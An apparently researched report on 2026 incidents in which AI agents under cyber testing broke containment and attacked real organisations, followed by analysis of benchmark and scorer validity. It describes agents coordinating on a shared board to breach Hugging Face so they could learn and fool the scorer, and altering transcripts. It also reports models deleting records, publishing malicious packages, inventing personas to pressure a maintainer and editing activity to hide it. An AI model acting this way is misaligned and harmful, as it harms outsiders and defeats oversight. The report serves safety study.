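On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents combined credentials like these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and began to break in. According to METR, most of the agents were trying to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the company's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

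In under 13 hours, the models went from running code on one server to controlling machines in several clusters. A reviewer reading the transcripts on Monday morning would have been too late to prevent it.

Agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it to relay their traffic. By OpenAI's count, they used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. None of these people or companies had agreed to take part in a test.

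Many of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Hugging Face had detected an AI agent in its systems, and agents in OpenAI's own hacking test had taken over an internal service three weeks earlier, so it would have been a reasonable precaution for OpenAI to search its own logs for traffic to Hugging Face.

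Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. On 13 July they became administrators of the rebuilt package service by stealing the key it used to issue credentials. Some of the stolen material stayed in a part of the service that anyone on the network could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found it and used it to become administrators again. That day, agents also gained full control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

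That tool finally raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later, and the agents read the secrets during that gap. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its own systems, and this linked the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

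### Isolation between runs

METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, under terms agreed with OpenAI. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes their sandboxes as separate. But about 1,200 agents communicated on the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

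These counts are probably close but not exact. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in that period. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They found mistakes in its work, and could not rule out that it had misled them about the behaviour of other agents, some of which were copies of itself.

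The numbers matter because testers usually think of a sandbox as isolating a model from the outside world. Isolation between runs is a separate property, and the messages of mid-May showed that a sandbox can pass a test of internet access and still lack it.

Without that separation, one agent's rare success spreads to the others. Suppose that one agent in a thousand can find a way out. If 10,000 agents run in true isolation, about ten will escape, and each will have to work out what to do next on its own. If they share a message board, every agent that reads about one escape can copy it. METR followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. It also concluded that the group reached some goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

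Estimating the risk from single runs would therefore have understated it. So would estimating it from one day's runs, since the agents of 19 July picked up material that others had left behind. To check isolation properly, an auditor has to look for anything one run can write and another can read, including after the first has ended. The check also has to cover tests of different models, as well as training runs that use the same services.

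Separation between runs also affects the results. Testers treat repeated attempts as independent when they calculate a model's success rate. If agents share their findings, the score may reflect the combined work of a thousand agents rather than one agent's ability.

### Would OpenAI's other safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI has since made two claims about what would have happened with safeguards that it already uses elsewhere. One is that the current version of its monitoring software, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI ran such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

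This is good evidence that warning signs appeared in the agents' reasoning early enough to be useful. METR's findings support this, since many agents aimed to disguise their actions from the automated scorer but showed little sign of trying to disguise their reasoning.

The monitor's performance on this case is weaker evidence of how it would handle the next incident. OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to recognise these behaviours after studying this case, so the monitor had an advantage it would not have had in July. A useful monitor also has to avoid too many false alarms, which is difficult in a test where the model is supposed to be planning attacks. It needs accurate records as well. OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, whereas METR found small-scale alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it received. OpenAI and METR may be describing different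 copies of the logs, but anyone relying on the monitor would need to know whether they are.

An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The alert of 27 June reached people who understood much of what was going on, and they let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause a run if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes, which addresses that mistake more directly than a better monitor would.

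The timing also limits the claim. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. A page a little more than a day earlier would have come early on 10 July, when agents had already been reaching the internet for two days and had taken over the application on Modal. It could have spared Hugging Face, but it would have come too late to prevent the containment failure. A much earlier page might also have protected the Modal customer.

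OpenAI also claims that its production software and standing instructions reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The technical report describes the experiments as preliminary and says the baseline was the lighter, generic instructions that OpenAI uses when it tests research models. It attributes the result to ChatGPT's setup in one place and to the setup of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in another. Because the software and the instructions changed together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

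Even so, an effect of that size suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on how OpenAI ran the models. But a written rule wasn't always enough, according to METR. The ExploitGym instructions had already told agents to use only the intended vulnerability and warned them that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and looked for ways around it. The Codex instructions are more general, and encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Forlini points out that OpenAI left the ExploitGym prompt out of its report, so outsiders can't compare the wording closely.

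It is also unclear whether testers could adopt the production setup without weakening the test. OpenAI measured how often the models compromised infrastructure, but a tester would also need to know whether the models still solved as many tasks with that setup. If they did, there would be little reason to run such tests without the production setup.

As a rough estimate, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face willing to attack. Seven agents might achieve little in a properly isolated environment. With a shared message board, though, thousands of others could learn one agent's way out, and the better instructions would have to stop every agent that read about it from using it.

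## What happened when the models had no barrier to break?

OpenAI's models got out by exploiting flaws, but in other tests that summer, models attacked real organisations through internet connections that were already open. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026. It found break-ins during tests that had been connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular, a company that makes cyber tests for AI developers, had built these tests for Anthropic. The following week, AISI discovered that models had been targeting real people in one of its own tests, where it had deliberately provided internet access.

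### The tests that Irregular built

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. On 23 July, the first day of the review, it stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, spread over six runs, in which models had broken into the systems of three organisations. None of the organisations had noticed. Every run was a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise. In its prompts, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but it set no limits on where they could look for the flag.

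The incident with the most serious impact involved Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs of one exercise. Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that matched a real company's web address. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic later reported that the model had also deleted records. The iCTF organisers had made the same naming mistake in 2008 with Softerror.com, but their network had no route to the public internet.

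Claude Mythos 5 caused another incident in a single run. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, expecting the fictional target to install it. It had spent most of the run trying to open an account, which involved looking for a usable email address and phone number. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model collected and used.

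The remaining incident involved an unreleased Anthropic research model. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real and kept attacking, because it assumed that any company with the right name that it could reach from the exercise must be part of it. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was in fact the correct year. The research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Later it noticed that the machine it had broken into belonged to a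 cloud account with no link to the exercise, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but it warned against reading much into three isolated incidents. When Anthropic later reran the research model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

The January incident that Anthropic's first search missed involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has studied it less closely than the others, but reports that the model broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. A working way to abort might have prevented the break-in. After finding this incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber tests and training runs, and found no other incident of similar severity.

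### One vendor, three developers

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from Irregular's tests. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had been given the same false statement that they had no internet access. In one test, the fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. This incident resembles the Opus 4.7 incident closely enough that both models may have been attempting the same exercise, although neither company has named the site.

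Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organisation's systems and made several changes there, according to Cyber Daily. Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that no model had escaped a sandbox.

The fault reached three developers because all three used the same supplier, Irregular. Irregular owns suites of tests that it can run on any company's model, and its *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes two that it had used on an earlier Meta model. A developer that uses an outside supplier gets more varied scenarios than it could build alone, along with any mistake in the supplier's environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply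 chain. Because the three disclosures may all go back to a single error, they are weak evidence of how often testers leave a connection open. They are more useful as evidence about the models, since models from three developers attacked real targets when the same opening was available.

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular but did not explain what each side had thought. Anthropic's prompts show that it expected the environment to be sealed. Either company could have checked this before the first run, but each could easily have assumed that the other had done so.

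A tester who tried to open a website only from the machine where the model started might have concluded that the environment was sealed. Mythos 5 reached the internet by using credentials it had found inside the exercise, at about its 30th action out of nearly 1,900. Anthropic's list of measures that could have prevented the incidents includes checking every path to the internet, watching the logs in real time and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly.

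A Meta spokesperson, whom Willison (2026) quotes, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", while Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own sandboxing, its detection of unusual activity and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. The question about authorisation applies even if Irregular made the technical mistake, because the developer decides whether to hand over a model without its usual filters.

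Irregular's own account is harder to establish. *AI Sandbox Escapes at Irregular* (Security Arsenal, 2026) reports that Irregular published a post-mortem in mid-August that blamed human oversight rather than its containment technology, and argued that realistic tests need internet access. The report also says the models "escaped" their sandboxes, which contradicts what Irregular, Anthropic and OpenAI have said, so its summary of the post-mortem may be unreliable elsewhere. If Irregular did make that argument, it does not excuse these tests, because their prompts ruled out internet access. OpenAI said on 4 August that Irregular was preparing a white paper on containment and secure cyber testing. It is unclear whether that paper has been published.

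### How much did the false prompt explain?

On 30 July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the harness and the way the tests were run, and less to a failure of the models' alignment. A model is aligned if it acts as its developers intend, including within the limits they set. Anthropic argued that it had given its models false information. Cyber tests often imitate real companies in detail, so a model that relies on its prompt has some reason to treat a realistic target as part of the exercise.

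Anthropic changed its position within weeks. On 31 August it attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, which it called motivated reasoning and recklessness. Motivated reasoning here meant that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and recklessness meant that they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic still counted the false statement as a contributing cause. On 9 September it added that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed, because it had based those claims on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

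Several experiments led to the revision. In one, Anthropic showed each output that Mythos 5 had received during the PyPI incident to a separate copy of the model, without any context. The copies classified 79% of these outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated about 1% of them as coming from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the context had biased the model. But the copies had not seen the false prompt either, so the gap may be partly due to the model relying on what Anthropic had told it.

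The results of another experiment are harder to explain as misplaced trust. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the moment when it was about to commit to the package plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. If the false belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made attacks less frequent.

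More direct wording did change what the model did. When Anthropic inserted a line identifying the host as live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Anthropic also reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when it had just read the reminder, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The experiment does not show whether a rule at the start of the run would have kept the model from forming the plan, or would have stopped influencing the model long before it published anything.

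For Opus 4.7, the prompt's bigger defect was probably that it didn't define the scope of the test. The model had worked out that the company was real, so the statement about internet access no longer misled it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An accurate prompt that still set no limits might not have helped much. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions rather than as claims about the environment.

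A false premise can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably, but like OpenAI's improved monitor, they had the advantage of coming after the incident.

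All of this is Anthropic's account of its own models. But the September version deserves more weight than the July one, because it is based on much more work and is less flattering to the company. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to other transcripts.

### AISI's open connection

AISI's incident happened between 25 and 28 July, while AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break through three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It also had no fine-grained limits on the internet connection the agents used to download tools, although it already had such limits in all its other evaluations.

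In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

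The odd traffic that alerted AISI on 28 July was data an agent had sent through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had been going on, in one run or another, since 25 July.

The open connection also linked runs that should have been separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's model had left in public. OpenAI's agents had to misuse a shared internal service to exchange messages, but AISI's agents could use an ordinary website. The runs could still have communicated this way no matter how well AISI had separated its sandboxes from each other.

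AISI attributed the behaviour partly to the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, and, in some runs, a prompt that AISI had misconfigured. The misconfigured prompt led the agents to conclude that they could not solve the task without leaving its scope. Irregular's testers had also given models false information, but about the network rather than the task. AISI does not think the misconfiguration fully explains the behaviour, because agents also left the task's scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

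AISI also had not told the agents to use the internet connection only for downloads or to leave real people alone. According to OpenAI, the prompt did list the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. Neither list included a software maintainer on GitHub. Contest organisers who list forbidden targets can miss some in the same way. AISI explained that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed these instructions.

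The last cause was that AISI had not revisited its earlier judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk, even as models improved. It had good reason to do so on 21 July, four days before the incident began. That day, AISI published its finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Four days was little time to redesign the test, but there was enough time to postpone it.

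### Why did Mythos 5 attack a real person?

During the AISI incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published on 23 October, examines whether this mistake explained the attack.

A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its commands so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they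 asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Like Anthropic's experiments, these results suggest that evidence about the target did little to stop the attack, while an explicit prohibition usually stopped it.

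In Anthropic's experiments, a single blunt statement that the host was real was enough to stop the original plan, but AISI's additions also included such statements and had no effect on the attack. This may be because Anthropic intervened before the model had committed to a plan, while AISI did so when the model was about to carry one out. Anthropic had already found that a few steps of the model's own activity could override an instruction.

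Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and examined the reasons it gave. They identified 15 kinds of argument that did not support the conclusion. In 90% of its answers, the model pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to have a reliable solution and that its designers must therefore control the maintainer. In 12%, it again cited the year 2026.

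All the faulty arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did. The researchers took this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. AISI's misconfigured prompts could have done damage through the argument that the exercise must have a solution. If a model assumes the task is solvable and has read that no permitted solution exists, it can conclude that the designers intended a forbidden one.

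The original summaries described real people as personas and parts of the environment as simulated. This may have made matters worse, because the model resumed work with the mistake already in its notes. That wording cannot be the main explanation, because the researchers had removed it before their experiments and Mythos 5 still attacked. Anthropic saw a related effect in the PyPI incident, where acknowledgements of possible real-world harm in the model's answers fell abruptly to almost zero after the first summary and jumped to about 40% after the second.

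Mythos 5 also concluded in AISI's case that real people were part of a simulation, though AISI does not list a false claim about internet access among the causes. Anthropic's false statement may have made that conclusion easier to reach in Irregular's tests, but the model could reach it without one.

Other models behaved similarly, though mostly less often. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test's scope. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Part of the difference may be due to models recognising the test. The newer Claude models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not tell whether they had become safer or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's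 score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated.

When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in these scenarios, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as a sign-up check it could not pass, rather than the limits of the task. It could therefore complete attacks more often where such obstacles are weaker, and testers do not control the sign-up checks on other people's websites.

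The study depends heavily on what models wrote about their own reasons, and the researchers say they cannot verify those explanations. AISI and Anthropic also shared findings while they worked, so their agreement on motivated reasoning is not fully independent. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

### Would a check have found the problem?

A configuration check would have exposed the fault in Irregular's tests. The developers had told their models that there was no internet access, but an auditor could have disproved this by reaching a public website from the machines in the exercise, without having to predict how the models would behave.

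At AISI, the same check would have found an internet connection that matched the plan, and the auditor could have approved it. Someone had to question the plan by asking what else a model could do with the connection, and whether an old judgement still held for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deployed only in June. Agents need permission to read from a website to download a tool, but they don't need to open accounts or post messages there. Blocking those actions would have prevented the fake identities and left the agents most of their tools. The connection still wouldn't have been completely safe, since OpenAI's agents had escaped through a download service.

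Each case also contained some of the other kind of fault. AISI's misconfigured prompts were an ordinary error that a tester could have caught by trying to solve the task from its instructions. Irregular's tests had design weaknesses that checking the network would not have revealed. One was that the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Another was that, in the exercise that led Mythos 5 to PyPI, a document described an employee who regularly installed a package that did not yet exist on the public registry. Anthropic is unsure whether publishing that package was the intended solution, but considers it plausible. If it was, the exercise needed a simulated registry, because the solution would otherwise have required the model to publish malicious software on the real one.

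## How can a weak harness make the score wrong?

An exercise that a model can't solve within the rules puts outsiders at risk and also produces a misleading score. The model either fails for reasons unrelated to its ability or passes by a route the testers didn't want to measure.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for trusting a score. Task validity means that models with the target skill can complete the task and models without it can't. Outcome validity means that the scorer records a pass if the model completed the task, and only then. A harness that fails either condition can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is.

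### Passing without the skill

Sometimes a model looks up the answer. Cybench, a benchmark of 40 CTF tasks, reuses challenges from past contests, and people have posted solutions to many of them online. CAISI searched its old transcripts and found that GPT-5 and o3, an older OpenAI model, had downloaded these solutions to get the flags. It confirmed only four passes obtained this way, though its search may have missed some.

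The answer can also be inside the sandbox. CAISI discovered that models had found a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file. Zhu and colleagues cite a similar fault in KernelBench, which tests whether models can write code for graphics chips. The harness left the correct results in the chip's memory, where the model's code could read them.

A scorer can also accept the wrong evidence. In CVE-Bench, the model has to exploit a known vulnerability in software on a server, and the scorer checks the server for a particular effect, such as a new file or a failure to respond. Some models flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. That could harm a real company, but it doesn't show that the model can exploit the vulnerability. Hamin and Edelman report that at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench passed by cheating, compared with at least 0.3% on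 Cybench. Several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so repairing those tasks would probably remove much of the error.

Some checks are so weak that a program can pass by doing nothing. τ-bench tests AI customer-service agents, and some of its tasks involve requests that the agent should refuse, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that a program returning empty responses passed these tasks. The program scored 38% overall, ahead of an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

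CTF tasks are better protected against guessing because flags are usually too long to guess. All 14 models in one CAISI analysis tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

### What audits of benchmarks have found

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, and ran experiments to confirm the problems it found. Seven benchmarks had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. On SWE-Lancer, one of the ten, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the programming. Using the checklist to improve CVE-Bench reduced its overestimate of models' ability by 33 percentage points.

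Other researchers have since adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a test in which a separate agent calculates every score with standard code, so the tested agent can't supply its own scoring program.

An audit of this kind shows that a model could cheat, but not how often models do. *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks* describes a demonstration with the same limit, in which UC Berkeley researchers got near-perfect scores on eight benchmarks without solving a single task. To find out whether a published score is inflated, someone has to read the transcripts behind it.

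Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They counted a run as misleading only if the model used a shortcut that the harness exposed and the scorer credited the result, or if the scorer credited invalid work even without such a shortcut. An AI judge made the initial decision, and the researchers' software checked that the evidence the judge cited existed.

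The share of audited runs that were misleading varied widely between benchmarks. It was 67% in Frontier Science, a set of research problems, mostly because the models had found the paper that a problem came from and copied its solution. It was also 67% in AutoLab, but based on only 36 runs. No other benchmark exceeded 22%, and several had no misleading runs.

For Frontier Science, the researchers ran the models 960 times and audited only the 494 runs that passed. About two-thirds of those passes were misleading, which is about a third of all attempts. For five other benchmarks, they picked out suspicious runs in advance, so those percentages don't show how common the problem is. In a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge missed 9 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest solutions. The benchmarks mainly covered programming, web research and machine learning,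 so the rates may not apply to hacking tests.

Shao and colleagues could measure the error in five cases by comparing the score with one obtained without the shortcut. The shortcuts added between 0.45 and 1.00 to scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest error came from a scorer that gave full marks to an empty submission. These were individual cases, so the average error across a benchmark could be much smaller.

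Some shortcuts are hard to recognise even in a transcript. In one test the researchers built, a program had to work out which variables in a dataset caused which others. The harness happened to list causes before effects. A solution that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 for one that did not. The shortcut solution's code looked like an ordinary attempt at the problem.

AISI used an AI monitor to search transcripts of hacking tests from five models and found that all five had tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This figure isn't comparable with CAISI's because AISI counted attempts and CAISI counted passes. AISI staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated those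 results. That review takes time and may not always make a test's results reliable. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Scores that are too low

A model can also fail because of something the testers did, such as giving it a dead target, as in the o1-preview case. Zhu and colleagues mention a less obvious case in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use simulated websites. The websites limited how many requests an agent could make, which stopped agents from finishing some tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If models consistently fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they pass only hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

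Missing tools and short time limits have a similar effect. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave each model two hours and one attempt at each task in the benchmark that OpenAI later used in July, with no specialist tools for analysing vulnerabilities. In longer runs, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. The two-hour limit therefore lowered the stronger model's score more and made the gap between the two models look smaller than it was.

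Safety training lowered some scores too. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks even though Wang and colleagues had switched off the developers' filters. The filters had a much larger effect. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked the model before its first command in 88% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

For safety decisions, a score that is too low is usually more dangerous than one that is too high. A developer who relies on it may release the model without the safeguards it needs, or test its successor in a sandbox that is too weak. A score that is too high may lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards.

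### What does an ExploitGym score measure?

ExploitGym's 898 tasks are based on real vulnerabilities. In each one, the model receives an input that triggers a known flaw in a program, and must turn it into an attack that runs code of the model's choosing. The flag is stored where the model can't reach it without such an attack.

A model could capture the flag through a flaw in the program other than the one specified. Wang and colleagues therefore had an AI judge read the transcript of every run that captured a flag, and counted a success only if the model had used the specified flaw. Mythos Preview had 157 successes from 226 captured flags, and GPT-5.5 had 120 from 210.

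The other 69 and 90 flags would mislead a tester who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is. But they should count in a test of how dangerous a model is, because finding and exploiting another flaw is at least as worrying as exploiting the one provided. Counting them or not also affects comparisons between models, since Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16 flags but by 37 successes.

The judges appear to be reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 58 transcripts by hand, and a judge running on GPT-5.5 matched their labels every time. A judge running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two attacks that had used an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview, so the 157 successes recorded for that model may include a few mistakes.

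The impossible tasks are a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues collected flaws from sources such as automated bug-finding systems, which can show that an input crashes a program but not that an attacker could take control of it. That can be very hard to determine, so the benchmark doesn't have a working solution for every task. METR reports that the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible with the specified flaw, but OpenAI's models had never solved only 198 tasks, or 22%. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's scorer didn't check which flaw a model had used, so a model could still pass a task that was impossible as written by using another flaw.

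An honest model cannot do well on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. With so many impossible tasks, they were probably right some of the time, but a correct diagnosis scored zero, the same as a failure. If the scorer rewarded models for not acting, a program that never does anything could pass, as τ-bench shows. To earn credit, a model would therefore have to give evidence that the task is impossible.

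### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

One of OpenAI's agents spent hours on its ExploitGym task before concluding that the flaw was useless, because the program discarded all the data the flaw affected. It then asked other agents for ideas, and its request was the first message on the board where agents later organised the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to check how they got them. According to METR, OpenAI had not included that judge in its version of the test.

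METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Most had more than one reason. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. Agents also tried to alter the records of their own work.

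OpenAI instead says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts overlap, since records of earlier attempts could reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it. Agents had also been looking for published material about their tasks before the attack began. But METR's explanation fits the impossible tasks better, because many agents were already confident that their task had no solution and had spent much of the previous two days looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

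The difference affects what a tester should fix. Keeping solutions out of reach would not have discouraged agents that wanted to learn about the scorer. Adding the missing judge would have made the scores more accurate, because it could have rejected flags that agents had generated themselves. But it might not have made the test safer, because the agents' belief that there was a judge led them to look for more elaborate ways to cheat. Removing the impossible tasks would have addressed both motives.

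### A worked example

Suppose a hacking test has 200 tasks, 20 of which are impossible. A model solves 80 tasks as intended and passes another 30 by taking shortcuts. The table shows three ways to calculate its score.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every pass | 110 of 200 | 55% |
| Count honest passes | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| Count honest passes and remove impossible tasks | 80 of 180 | 44% |

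Suppose the developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 50%. The model gets them with a score of 55%, but not with 40% or 44%.

The 55% figure can hide progress, even though it looks like the cautious choice. If the developer repairs the test and the next model legitimately solves 90 of the 180 possible tasks, it will score 50%. The developer might conclude that the new model is weaker, even though it solved ten more tasks than the old one.

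The 40% figure is fair for comparing models on the same 200 tasks, but not for comparing a model with a fixed threshold. Even a perfect model could score only 90%, so the threshold is harder to reach than the developer intended.

The 44% figure is the best of the three for a decision about safeguards, but it may still be too low. The model might have solved some of the 30 tasks without a shortcut. If it could have solved all 30, its score would be 110 of 180, or 61%. The developer can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on without closing the shortcuts and rerunning those tasks.

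A shortcut can also be evidence of hacking skill. Finding a published answer takes little skill, but a model that passed by breaking into the scorer has shown that it can break into a computer. The developer should consider that when deciding how strong to make the next sandbox, even if the pass doesn't count towards the score.

### What flawed tasks teach a model

Developers also use tasks like these for reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In training, a fault that would make a single test result wrong can teach the model a habit. In an example from OpenAI, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a simulated social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time, and the scorer rewarded it.

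Anthropic tested how far such habits can spread. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's real training environments, each a set of tasks with a way to score them. They chose environments that models had already cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. They then put the model through hacking tests with simulated command results, as AISI did with Mythos 5.

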